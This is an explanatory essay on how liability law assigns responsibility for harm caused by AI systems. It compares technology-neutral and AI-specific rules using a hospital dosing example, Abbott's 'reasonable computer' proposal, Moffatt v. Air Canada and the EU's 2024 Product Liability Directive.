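# Technology-neutral and AI-specific rules for assigning liability

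## What a liability rule decides and what neutrality means

Liability law determines who bears the cost when one party's activity harms another. Most of it belongs to tort law, the branch of private law that lets an injured person sue for compensation with or without a contract between the parties. Courts developed tort law in disputes about people and the things they handle, such as carriages, cattle, boilers and, later, mass-produced goods. Lawmakers can leave harm from an artificial intelligence (AI) system to the rules that already govern a person or any other software, or they can write a rule for AI alone.

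A technology-neutral rule applies the same way regardless of which technology, if any, someone used. An AI-specific rule applies only if an AI system, as the law defines it, played a part in the harm. A liability rule has several parts and can be technology-neutral in some and AI-specific in others, although people usually argue as if the two were opposites.

### The parts of a liability rule

Suppose a hospital patient receives the wrong dose of a drug, and the injury costs the patient $200,000 in further treatment and lost earnings. Before a court can order anyone to pay, it has to know whom the liability rule protects. The rule clearly covers the patient, but it may be less clear whether it covers a relative who falls ill from the shock of watching. The court also has to know whether it is judging someone's conduct, such as the pharmacist's arithmetic or the hospital's purchasing, or a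 thing, such as an infusion pump. It then needs a standard, such as what a careful pharmacist would have done or how safe the public is entitled to expect a pump to be.

The rule also requires causation, meaning that the wrong dose, and not the illness that brought the patient to hospital, did the damage. Rules of proof decide who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Normally the patient does, because the person who sues has to prove the claim, but lawmakers can soften this with a presumption, a fact the court takes as proved unless the other side disproves it. Finally, the rule determines which kinds of loss are covered and who has to pay, who need not be the person who made the mistake.

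The choice of liability rule can depend on the kind of loss. Soyer and Tettenborn (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and civil liability*, point out that English tort law regularly distinguishes between personal injury, harm to dignity or reputation, property damage and purely financial loss, and they see no reason to treat AI differently. They propose strict liability for injury and death caused by AI, a special fault-based rule for harm to dignity and reputation, and no change to the law on property damage and purely financial loss. Under this proposal, strict liability would apply if a dosing program injured a patient, but existing law would apply if it ordered too much stock for the pharmacy.

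Lawyers have names for the most common combinations of these parts. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A driver who reads a text message and hits a cyclist must pay, because a careful driver would have watched the road. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), courts decide what care was reasonable by weighing the foreseeable risk, how severe the harm could be and how burdensome the precautions would have been. Strict liability is liability for harm even when the defendant took reasonable care. A firm that blasts rock with dynamite must pay for the neighbour's cracked wall even if it laid the charge carefully.

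Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for harm caused by a defective product, so the manufacturer of a kettle whose handle snaps must compensate the person it scalds. Lawyers often class this as strict liability because the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. They must still prove a defect, which may be no easier for a complicated machine. Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, liable for a wrong committed by another. For example, a delivery company must pay when its driver carelessly reverses into a parked car while making deliveries. If the driver did nothing wrong, the company is not vicariously liable.

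### One wrong dose from three sources

The patient's wrong dose could have come from a pharmacist employed by the hospital, a fixed-formula calculator or a learned model. A fixed-formula calculator is a program in which a programmer has written out the arithmetic, such as milligrams per kilogram of body weight, less an adjustment for weak kidneys. A learned model is a program whose method was derived from the records of past patients and never written down by anyone. The patient, the dose and the $200,000 are the same in all three cases. No careful pharmacist would have given this dose, the hospital chose its software with reasonable care, and nobody on the ward had reason to doubt the figure.

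With the pharmacist, the claim is routine. The court compares the pharmacist with a careful one, finds negligence, and the hospital pays as employer.

No such comparison is available for the calculator. The court would examine the conduct of the developer, which built the program, or the deployer, which put it to use (here, the hospital). If the formula contains a misplaced decimal point, an expert can find the line, and the patient can argue that a careful developer would have caught it in testing. The patient might also sue over a defective product, but traditional law can make that difficult. Soyer and Tettenborn, writing about English law as it stood in early 2023, thought pure AI was almost certainly not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, because it is not tangible, while software built into a physical object at the time of manufacture might be covered. The same reasoning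 could exclude a calculator that the hospital downloads. The patient would have a better chance if the same code had been installed in a pump at the factory.

The learned model may contain no faulty line of code. The developer may have trained and tested it as a careful developer would, and it may still fail on this patient, in which case nobody was negligent. Vicarious liability does not help the patient either, because it makes the hospital liable for its employees' wrongs, and the model is neither an employee nor a person capable of committing a legal wrong. If the product claim also fails, the patient bears the whole $200,000.

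Soyer and Tettenborn argue that tort law rests on human capability and moral agency. This causes no problem with what they call "dumb" machines, because it is enough to ask whether the people in charge were at fault or the machine was defective. But developers do not build AI systems to be readily understandable, and they often build them to run without supervision, so a rule under which nobody pays unless a human ought to have noticed a problem will leave many victims with nothing. Soyer and Tettenborn write that it "cannot be right" for an error to bring damages when a human makes it but not when an algorithm does.

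This contrast is slightly oversimplified. A judge might well find the hospital careless for letting any program set doses unchecked, and the more extreme the dose, the easier that finding becomes. A calculator can also have a flaw that no reasonable test would have exposed, which leaves its victim no better off than the model's. And a pharmacist who makes an excusable mistake is not negligent, so that patient goes uncompensated too. The outcome depends on whether someone can trace the error to a person's carelessness. Learned models probably produce more errors that can't be traced this way, but calculators and pharmacists produce them too.

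### Where technology neutrality comes from

An obvious response is to demand that the law treat all three cases alike, which is usually called "technology neutrality". The idea developed in fields that had little to do with compensating injured people. The United States Copyright Act of 1976 protected works in any tangible medium "now known or later developed". Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, treats this as the clearest expression of neutrality in the statute. The idea entered internet policy in the 1990s. In its 1997 framework for electronic commerce, the Clinton White House warned that regulation, especially if specific to one technology, was likely to be outmoded by the time governments enacted it. It also wanted taxation to be neutral between conventional and electronic trade. But in the same document it told governments to recognise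 the unique qualities of the internet and not to assume that the rules for telephones and television would fit it.

Telecommunications law supplied a definition of technology neutrality. Europe had separate rules for telephone, cable and mobile networks, which made less and less sense as those networks converged. The European Union's *Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002), in force until December 2020, required member states to ensure that their regulators took the utmost account of the desirability of neutral regulation, meaning regulation that "neither imposes nor discriminates in favour of" a particular type of technology. Regulators could still promote specific services, such as digital television, where this was justified. Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, calls neutrality a popular slogan in European digital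 lawmaking and finds it in the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act.

Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, found that advocates of technology neutrality were using the term in several different senses. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, identify three. A technical standard can be neutral because it states a result, such as a limit on radio interference, and leaves the engineering to the firm. A body of law can be neutral because the same principles apply whatever the technology. And a regulator can be neutral by declining to push the market towards a favoured technology. Liability debates mostly concern the second sense, but arguments for the other two tend to get mixed in. For example, evidence that performance standards help engineers to innovate has little bearing on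 whether a patient should recover $200,000.

Rules written in general terms last longer but also provide less legal certainty, a trade-off that Koops (2006) describes in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* The rule "Take reasonable care when dosing" will never go out of date, but a developer cannot tell in advance what it requires. By contrast, "Have a second person check every dose above 50 milligrams" is clear but may be useless in five years. Koops would mix abstract and concrete rules and review them periodically, with the balance depending on how fast the technology changes and how urgently people need certainty.

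Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is more pessimistic about what drafting can achieve. A rule that every car must have ABS brakes favours one device. A lawmaker might instead require every car to be able to stop from a given speed within a given distance on a wet road, which treats every kind of brake now on sale equally. But if someone invented a car that brakes poorly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits, that car would break the rule even though it serves the rule's purpose. The lawmaker could keep making the rule more general, but would end up with "All must act so as to preserve human life", which no car maker could use. Bennett Moses concludes that no single statute can guarantee neutrality, but that a legal system as a whole can be neutral, with courts, agencies and law reform bodies adjusting the rules as technology changes.

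The negligence standard, "take reasonable care", is nearly as abstract as the useless rule about human life. It works because judges have spent well over a century filling in its details, based on how people behave.

The most systematic criticism of technology neutrality came from copyright. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016), as summarized by Linford, gives four reasons why the neutrality of the 1976 Copyright Act defeats its own aims. First, legislators cannot predict what it will cost to apply old law to new technology. Second, general wording leaves many borderline cases unclear, and legislatures do not clarify them because they assume neutral statutes need no updating. Third, results depend on the judge's perspective. The music-sharing services Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let users download songs without paying, but courts found different grounds of liability,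 partly because the systems worked differently internally. Fourth, neutrality is something of a pretence, since extending old rules to new businesses protects established ones.

The first three objections apply fairly well to the wrong dose. Legislators who wrote "product" into a statute in the 1980s could not have estimated the effects of applying it to learned models, and whether the word covers downloaded software is a standard example of an unclear boundary. A judge who looks only at the output sees the same wrong dose in all three cases, while a judge who looks at how it was produced sees a tired pharmacist, a typing error and a statistical model. The objection that neutrality protects incumbents applies poorly. The old rule favours the newcomer here, because a hospital that replaces its pharmacist with a model may shed a liability.

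Linford accepts much of Greenberg's account of the problem but doubts the solution, which is to replace the general wording with a list of technological categories. Linford replies that this only replaces one unclear boundary with many, and that neutrality is not a pretence if the legislature chose it knowingly. Both replies matter for AI, where a specific statute needs a definition of AI that has unclear boundaries too.

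### Neutral wording and neutral effect

Distinguishing neutral wording from neutral effect clears up much of this confusion. A rule is neutral in wording if its text does not distinguish between technologies, and neutral in effect if it leaves people in comparable positions equally well off whichever technology caused the harm.

Neutral wording is neither necessary nor sufficient for a liability rule to have a neutral effect. The rule "anyone who supplies a dose must take reasonable care" mentions no technology, but on the facts assumed above, the pharmacist's patient collects $200,000 under it and the model's patient collects nothing. The rule "the deployer of an AI system is liable for any dose that a careful pharmacist would not have given" singles out AI, but it puts the two patients in the same position.

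European telecommunications rules produced a similar split. Regulators applied one competition test to every network, but Maxwell and Bourreau report that mobile operators were largely free of economic regulation at the retail level while established fixed-line companies faced significant burdens. Kamecke and Koerber (2008), writing on the same framework, held that judging whether a regulatory policy is technologically neutral requires an economic analysis of its effects.

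Technology can also change the effect of a liability rule even when its wording stays the same. At common law, the owner of an animal was liable for damage it did on someone else's land. To protect cattle drovers, some American states passed statutes that let farmers recover only if they had put up a lawful fence. While fencing was expensive, the range stayed open. Then barbed wire made it cheap to enclose large tracts, and farmers fenced them. The statutes no longer kept the land open for cattle so, as Bennett Moses observes, the farmers won in the end despite having lost in the legislature.

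Whether the unequal result in the dosing case is a fault in the rule depends on whether one compares the patients' injuries or the defendants' conduct. Judged by their injuries, the two patients are alike in every way that matters to them, so it is arbitrary to compensate only one. Soyer and Tettenborn take this view, objecting to distinctions "between equally deserving claimants". A defender of negligence can reply that the rule already treats everyone the same, because it makes careless people pay, and the pharmacist was careless while the developer was not. Much of the dispute over neutrality and AI liability is about which of these comparisons counts, and careful wording will not settle it.

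Bennett Moses accepts that a law may treat technologies differently where they really differ, and suggests that junk faxes arguably deserve tighter rules than junk email because their costs differ. *The AI Act Should Be Technology Neutral* (2023), from the Washington think tank ITIF, likewise argues that neutrality does not require identical rules and that policymakers should address any risks found only in AI. It objects that the European Union's AI Act covered far more than the uninterpretable machine-learning systems that posed such risks. This position is sensible, but it allows anyone who can point to a novel risk to present an AI-specific rule as neutral.

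### Five types of rule

Sorting rules simply into neutral and AI-specific therefore hides too much. The rules lawmakers have proposed or could adopt fall into five types.

| Type of rule | A version for the wrong dose | What it means for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-neutral | Whoever supplies a dose that a careful pharmacist would not have given pays for the harm | The same claim against the hospital in all three cases |
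| Software-neutral | The developer of any defective dosing software pays for the harm | The same claim for calculator and model; the pharmacist's patient still relies on negligence |
| AI-specific, adding liability | The developer of an AI system pays for any wrong dose it produces | A stronger claim for the model's patient than for the other two |
| AI-specific, reducing liability | The developer of an AI system that met an approved safety standard is immune | The model's patient may lose a claim that the calculator's patient keeps |
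| AI-specific, barring a defence | No developer or deployer may plead that an AI system acted on its own | One obstacle gone; the patient must still prove carelessness or a defect |

An actor-neutral rule treats a human, a conventional program and an AI system alike. Courts sometimes arrive at one by analogy. The English tort of deceit traditionally required that the lie deceive a human, until a judge confirmed in 2007 that giving false information to a computer also counts. Support for leaving AI to general law of this kind is strong in parts of American policy debate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the urge to legislate for each new technology, from the printing press to generative AI, is deeply intuitive but often wrong. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) favours regulation that "punishes bad outcomes no matter the means", and notes that the law already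 forbade killing people with a hammer or an automobile. Taken literally, that formula goes well beyond existing negligence law, which punishes bad outcomes only when careless conduct leads to them. This is why the model's patient can receive no compensation. A rule that looked only at outcomes would impose strict liability on everyone, including pharmacists, which few supporters of existing law want.

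In the same debate, the Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* argues against neutrality because legislators who are not allowed to name a technology end up writing abstract rules that companies can easily exploit.

A software-neutral rule treats AI and all other software alike but may treat human conduct differently. The leading example is the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product. Under such a rule, a court does not have to decide whether a dosing program counts as AI, but any difference between how the law treats the program and how it treats a pharmacist remains.

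Among AI-specific rules that add liability, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 would have eased the victim's burden of proof. Rhode Island's bill S0358, as AI Frontiers described it in June 2025, went further. The developer of a covered model would be liable for injury to people other than its users whenever the model's actions would count as negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had been careful. The bill also included a presumption that the AI had whatever state of mind the tort requires. Its wording is AI-specific, and it adds to developers' liability under ordinary negligence. Yet if the bill covered the dosing model and the patient did not count as its user, the patient would recover much as the pharmacist's patient does, but from the developer instead of the hospital. Opponents can therefore call the bill discrimination against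 AI while supporters call it parity, because they rely on different senses of neutrality.

California's SB 813, as it stood in June 2025, would instead have shielded developers from liability claims if they complied with standards set by third parties. In the dosing case, that protection matters most when the developer met the standard but was still careless, because the patient could otherwise have recovered damages under ordinary negligence law.

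An AI-specific rule that bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted independently stops them from treating AI differently from other tools. Nobody would accept that argument from a hospital about its calculator, and the rule prevents the hospital from making it about its AI model. This is close to a principle that Soyer and Tettenborn put first: the same decision should not create liability when a human makes it and none when an AI does, "or vice versa". But barring the defence does not give an injured patient a claim. If the developer and the hospital both took reasonable care, they do not need the defence, and the patient still cannot show that anyone was negligent.

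Soyer and Tettenborn's own scheme conflicts with the "vice versa". They confine the demand for equal treatment to fault-based liability, and propose strict liability where AI causes injury or death. If the wrong dose in the example were one that even a careful pharmacist might have given, the pharmacist's patient would have no claim in negligence, but the model's patient would have a claim under their scheme. To treat the two patients identically, a court would have to hold the model to the standard of a careful pharmacist, which requires some account of what it means for a machine to be careful.

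## Holding a machine to the standard of a careful person

*The Reasonable Robot* (2020), by the law professor Ryan Abbott, gives the fullest account of what a careful machine would be. Abbott proposes "AI legal neutrality", the principle that "the law should not discriminate between AI and human behavior". Applied to accidents, this is a strong form of actor-neutral rule. For example, a court would look at the dose a patient received, regardless of whether a pharmacist or a program chose it.

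Abbott argues that people are better off when humans and machines compete on their merits. His argument does not rest on fairness to machines. He thinks AI lacks the interests that would make it deserve rights, and he does not advocate legal personhood for it. Unequal treatment can favour either side. Tax law favours the machine, because an American employer who replaces a worker with software avoids wage taxes, while tort law, on his account, favours the person. He proposes neutrality as a default that lawmakers may depart from for good reasons, and he would not let it displace transparency or accountability.

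### From the careful pharmacist to the careful computer

Abbott (2018) first worked out his tort proposal in *The Reasonable Computer*, which compares three imagined crane accidents on a building site. In the first, a crane operator misjudges the drop-off point and lets a steel frame fall on a passer-by. In the second, a crane tips over in normal use and lands on someone. In the third, a computer running an unmanned crane drops a frame by making the same mistake as the operator. Under American law as he describes it, the operator would be liable in negligence, while the makers of the other two cranes would face strict product liability. Abbott would group the unmanned crane with the operator, because the computer has taken over the operator's job and made the operator's mistake.

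Abbott claims that the existing division penalises machines even when they are safer than people. An employer owes nothing for an accident that its careful employee could not have avoided, but a manufacturer may owe full damages for a defect that no amount of care would have prevented, and it passes the cost on to buyers. Abbott's arithmetic is about drivers, but it applies equally well to doses. Suppose a pharmacist injures 100 patients per million doses and a dosing program injures 10. If each handles a million doses, 110 patients are injured. Making the program ten times safer only reduces the total to 101, whereas replacing the pharmacist with a second copy of the program reduces it to 20. Abbott would therefore accept a weaker incentive to perfect the machine in return for its wider use.

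Strict liability puts a safer machine at a financial disadvantage only if the machine is just modestly safer than a person. Suppose carelessness accounts for 60 of the 100 injuries the pharmacist causes. At $200,000 each, the hospital owes $12 million. A developer that had to pay for all 10 injuries its program causes would owe $2 million. The program would be more expensive than the pharmacist only if it injured more than 60 patients. Strict liability reduces the advantage of a machine that is ten times safer but doesn't reverse it.

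Under Abbott's alternative, strict liability applies until the supplier proves that its machine is safer on average than a person doing the same task. An injured patient could contest the developer's figures with hospital records. If the developer had predicted one injury per 20,000 doses and the records showed one per 5,000, the program would be doing worse than the pharmacist, and strict liability would return. Abbott considered letting manufacturers rely on a good-faith belief that their machines were safe, but thought this would give them less reason to monitor what happened after the sale.

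A program qualifies if it determines for itself how to complete a task that a person could reasonably do, whether it uses a fixed formula or a learned model. The dosing software in an infusion pump might qualify, but the pump's motor would not, because nobody could do what the motor does.

Once the supplier has proved average safety, the court compares the machine's act with what a reasonable person would have done. It does not ask how carefully anyone designed the machine or what the machine was "thinking". This approach suits negligence better than rules that require intent. If the act falls short, the supplier pays, since a computer owns nothing and would not be deterred by damages. Abbott considered holding the machine's owner liable, much as an employer is liable for an employee. He preferred the manufacturer because owners may be the most likely victims and manufacturers are best placed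 to improve safety. Only the second reason applies to a hospital, which owns or licenses the program but is not its victim.

Abbott would then raise the standard as machines improve. Once programs are safer than pharmacists, a court would judge a pharmacist's dose against the dose a program would have given. The patient would have to show that a program could have done the task and that using one was practicable, which it would not be if suitable programs were unavailable or too expensive, or if regulations required a human. People held to this standard would be close to strictly liable, because their best efforts would often fall short. Abbott's main example is human drivers. Courts would apply the standard to the programs themselves only later, comparing one dosing program with others, because he does not want a machine to face a higher standard than a human defendant.

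Abbott finds a precedent for demanding more than a person's best efforts in *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case. The court refused to lower the standard of ordinary prudence for a defendant of below-normal intelligence. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes later defended that rule, arguing that the slips of a "hasty and awkward" man trouble his neighbours no less than guilty neglect would. Abbott expects that all people will one day be hasty and awkward compared with computers.

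A milder version keeps the reasonable person as the standard, and the test is whether that person would have used the program. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), a legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led initiative, after consulting experts including Abbott. In July 2026, Legal IT Insider reported in *AI liability clarified?* that, according to the statement, professionals may be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have used it.

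Abbott had rejected this version in 2018. If a program is safer in general but weak on one rare condition, a pharmacist who sensibly handles a patient with that condition without the program might look careless. Comparing the two doses avoids that result. Yet in a later interview, The Breaker's *AI challenges traditional concepts of human exceptionality*, he came much closer to the version he had rejected. He suggested that a person who drove and hurt someone, when an AI that never crashed was available, would probably have been negligent in choosing to drive.

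### The wrong dose in court

In the dosing case, the developer would begin with figures showing that the learned model injures fewer patients than pharmacists do. The patient would then call an expert pharmacist, who need not know anything about machine learning, to testify that no careful colleague would have given this dose to a patient of this weight and kidney function. On the assumed facts, that testimony is enough to make the developer owe $200,000, even though it trained and tested the model carefully. In the tort chapter of *Reasonable Robots*, Abbott (2020) expects a test focused on activity to be simpler to administer than one focused on design, and in this case it clearly is.

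The model's patient is now as well off as the pharmacist's patient, although the developer pays instead of the hospital. If a pharmacist had carelessly approved the model's figure, the pharmacist and the developer might both be liable. Abbott would then apply the ordinary rules of joint and several liability, which can let the patient collect the full amount from either party. If a careful pharmacist might have given the same dose, perhaps because a laboratory had mislabelled a blood sample, neither patient would recover damages for the choice of dose.

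Abbott's proposal fits less well where strict product liability does not cover software, because a supplier has a reason to prove its machine's safety only if it would otherwise face a stricter rule. Soyer and Tettenborn thought that English law does not treat pure AI as a product. If they are right, a careful developer that failed to prove its model safe would be judged under ordinary negligence and owe nothing, so it would do better not to disclose its safety figures. A lawmaker there would have to make Abbott's test compulsory, and the test would then increase the developer's liability, which Abbott wanted to reduce.

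### Judging the dose or judging the design

In an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, the court would examine the developer's own work, including its training data, testing and decision to release the model. Judging the dose and judging the design often give the same answer. The answers differ when a system's mistakes are rare but very strange.

Suppose all 10 of the program's injuries per million doses are tenfold overdoses that any pharmacy student would have caught, and that they are caused by an unusual way of writing a patient's date of birth. A court may well find the developer not at fault if it judges the program's design, because the program injures a tenth as many patients as a pharmacist and no reasonable test would have exposed the flaw. But it will find the developer at fault for all 10 injuries if it judges each dose individually.

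Conversely, a developer might release a program with almost no testing, and the program might then make a dosing error that a careful pharmacist could also have made. The dose passes Abbott's test, but the developer is still negligent under the ordinary test, and the patient can recover if proper testing would have caught the error.

Abbott discusses a program of the first kind, which reads medical scans better than physicians overall but is worse at detecting lung cancer. The negligence standard applies because of the program's overall record, but the supplier is still likely to be liable if the program misses a cancer that a physician should have found. Abbott considers this an advantage of the rule, because the supplier still has a reason to fix the weakness and the victim can still recover damages.

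Abbott's rule gives very little relief to a supplier whose machine injures patients only through errors no careful person would make. That supplier pays for every injury, just as it would under strict liability. Patients might even do better than under strict product liability, because they would not have to prove a defect. The rule reduces liability only for errors that careful people also make. For those errors, the supplier has no financial reason to outperform a careful pharmacist until the courts raise the standard, so the later stages of Abbott's proposal matter more than they first appear to.

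There is still a good argument for judging the dose rather than the design. To judge the design, a court has to decide how much testing would have been worth its cost, usually with less information than the developer has. If the developer has to pay for each bizarre overdose, it can make that calculation itself. But it then has no assurance that good engineering will protect it from liability, and it could reasonably object that nobody holds a pharmacist's university liable for each of the pharmacist's mistakes.

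### An airline answers for its chatbot

Ordinary law can reach a similar result without any new test. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot told Moffatt that a passenger who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that stated the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets in both directions and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the refund.

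Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

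The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which covers careless statements that mislead people who reasonably rely on them. Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada never explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the bereavement rate, so the damages came to C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

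Formally, Rivers judged the airline's care, not the chatbot's act. But Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the decision contains no findings about how it was built or tested. A misleading answer that the airline could not excuse was enough to make it liable. This comes close to judging the output, although a company with good testing records might fare better. Rivers also compared the chatbot to a web page rather than to an employee at a ticket desk, so the reasoning is closer to software neutrality than to Abbott's principle. And Rivers held the deployer liable, whereas Abbott would hold the supplier liable.

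The decision is weak authority. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list, called it low-level and thought it analysed the problem only superficially. The dispute was between a company and its own customer over a small financial loss. According to Legal IT Insider, the English statement of July 2026 also rejects the idea that a business can avoid responsibility simply because a chatbot produced the false information. It takes the view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms downstream, whereas Abbott's test would make them liable if the model's act fell below a careful person's standard. The statement does not bind courts, as Pinsent Masons noted when the draft came out in January 2026.

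### Objections to the comparison

Craig (2022), in *The Relational Robot*, calls AI legal neutrality an interesting proposition but a potentially dangerous default. Craig argues that Abbott's principle draws a false equivalence because it concentrates on the individual person or thing, relies too heavily on analogy, and so loses touch with the purposes of the law. Craig would define neutrality as consistency in pursuing those purposes, and would allocate rights and responsibilities by considering the relationships they shape. Craig's examples come from patents and copyright, but the criticism also applies to the ward, where comparing only the doses ignores a pharmacist's ability to telephone a nurse about an odd request or notice that a patient looks frightened.

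Abbott (2020), in *Alternative Perspectives on AI Legal Neutrality*, had already argued that his principle is coherent even though it allows the law to treat AI and people differently. His aim in tort is also to reduce accidents, so he and Craig are closer here than their labels suggest. But Abbott's defense weakens the principle, because if any good reason justifies a departure, neutrality mostly determines who has to argue for one. His tort proposal is unequal from the start, since a program's supplier must prove that the program is safer than average before negligence applies, while a pharmacist doesn't have to prove that they are safer than average.

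Copying creates another difficulty. A careless pharmacist harms the patients of one hospital, but if 300 hospitals run the same program and a faulty update injures one patient in each, the damages come to $60 million. Abbott's rule can address part of this problem, because the developer owes each patient separately and the program's average safety record includes every copy. But the rule cannot make an insolvent developer pay, and it does not deal well with the period after the first injury. A careful pharmacist who learns of a mistake stops making it, while the program repeats it until someone intervenes. Whether the developer intervened quickly enough is a question about the developer's conduct, so a court would have to keep the ordinary negligence claim available alongside the new test.

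Copying a program also concentrates harm on particular people. Pharmacists differ in which patients they misjudge, but a program that misjudges patients with a rare kidney disorder does so in every hospital that uses it. Abbott accepts this if total accidents fall and the affected group does not suffer disproportionate harm. The second condition is harder to meet when there are many copies.

A court has more discretion in choosing the comparator than the phrase "careful pharmacist" suggests. The pharmacist could be a generalist or a specialist in a children's hospital, and might have only the patient's electronic record or be able to walk to the bedside. If the record omits the patient's weight, a pharmacist who can go to the bedside would ask for it. A supplier whose program guessed the weight would lose under that comparison, but might win if the court compared the program with a pharmacist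 who had to work from the same incomplete record.

For the later stage, when computers set the standard, Abbott mentions customary, average and safest technology as possible benchmarks without choosing between them. If courts used the safest program, every other developer would be liable for any dosing error that program would have avoided. If they used custom, an industry in which everyone skipped the same check would set its own standard. Abbott makes a fair point that the standard would be easier to prove, because a reasonable computer is less nebulous than a reasonable person. A court could run the patient's record through rival programs and see what they recommend, provided someone had kept the record and the relevant versions.

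No person could track the blood chemistry of every patient in a hospital second by second. Abbott's test covers only work that a person could reasonably do, so ordinary product liability would continue to apply to tasks like this. Abraham and Sharkey, in the abstract of *Untangling AI Liability* that Robinette posted, go further and argue that different uses and harms call for different regimes, whether negligence, products liability, strict liability or legislation.

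Under this standard, some injured patients receive nothing because a careful person might have made the same error. Abbott answers that most consumers would probably prefer a lower risk of injury to better odds of compensation, and that they can buy insurance. It is plausible that people would choose this in advance, at least if they share in the lower risk. But that does little for a patient left with a $200,000 loss, and insurance suits motorists, whom Abbott mainly has in mind, better than people who arrive at a hospital already ill.

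But 40 of the 100 injuries the pharmacist causes in the example also involve no carelessness, and those patients receive nothing either. Making the developer pay for such errors would mean either giving up equal treatment or making hospitals strictly liable for their pharmacists' errors as well.

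## Treating all software as a product

European lawmakers have stopped treating software and human professionals alike. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the maker of a defective program has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the maker took every reasonable care, while a patient harmed by a pharmacist still has to prove carelessness. The directive replaces a 1985 text that never mentioned software and left lawyers arguing about whether "product" covered it. It applies the same rules to fixed-formula calculators and learned models as to physical products such as kettles and infusion pumps.

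The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A dosing program released on or before that date stays under the 1985 rules. Until a correction in May 2026, the text read "after 9 December", which would have left anything launched on 9 December under neither directive. The cutoff is harder to apply to a program that hospitals use over the internet than to a kettle, which leaves the factory once. A court may have to decide whether a model released in 2025 is a new product when another hospital licenses it in 2027. A large enough update would probably bring the model under the new rules, because the European Union treats a substantially modified product as essentially new from the moment of the change.

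The directive takes effect through national statutes, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, an injured patient cannot enforce the directive directly against a developer, because under the settled case law of the EU's Court of Justice, a directive binds states and not private companies. The judge would have to interpret the country's old statute in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. The directive forbids both stricter and laxer national rules except where it expressly permits them.

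### Finding a defendant

The European Union defines a product as any movable thing, expressly including electricity, raw materials and software. The preamble adds that it makes no difference whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The English patient's claim depended on whether someone had installed the code in a pump at the factory, but the EU definition doesn't make that distinction.

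Information is not a product, however, so the directive does not cover a dosing table in an e-book. It does cover a calculator that applies the same table to a patient's weight. A chatbot that answers a nurse's question about a dose is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that the nurse only received information, but the patient probably has the better argument, because the exclusion concerns the content of digital files, and the chatbot's answer was not already written in one.

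The obvious defendant is the manufacturer, a term that covers anyone who develops software, puts their own name on software someone else developed, or develops it for their own use. A hospital that writes its own dosing program is a manufacturer. A hospital that retrains a model it bought on its own patients' records may also become one, if the retraining increases the risk and changes the model's performance in a way the original maker had not foreseen. A hospital that only licenses and uses the program is not liable under the directive, so the patient would have to sue it for ordinary negligence.

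If the dosing firm built its product on a larger company's general-purpose language model, the larger company is the manufacturer of a component. If that component was defective, the patient can claim the full amount from either firm. The larger company can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the design of the dosing product. It would presumably argue that its model was sound for general text and that the dosing firm chose to use it to calculate doses.

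If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, the patient can sue a fulfilment service, meaning a firm that does at least two of warehousing, packing, addressing and dispatching. Downloaded software doesn't need these services, so if a foreign developer supplies a program directly over the internet and has no representative in the EU, the patient may be able to sue only the developer abroad. Makers of medical devices have to appoint a representative, so this gap matters less for dosing software than for an ordinary chatbot.

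Free and open-source software is exempt if its authors develop or supply it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for any defects in that software.

### What the public may expect of a program

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The expectations of a particular patient or hospital do not matter. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products and, for a product meant to prevent damage, its failure to do so. The last factor would help a patient whose hospital had bought software to flag dangerous doses. A warning does not make an otherwise unsafe product safe, so a developer cannot protect itself by displaying "a pharmacist must check every figure" on the screen, particularly as foreseeable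 use includes use by people who are not concentrating.

The court must also consider whether the product can keep learning after release. The European Union concludes in the preamble that if a product's design lets it develop unexpected behavior, and that behavior hurts someone, the manufacturer is still liable. A developer therefore gains little by showing that nobody told the model to give the dose it gave.

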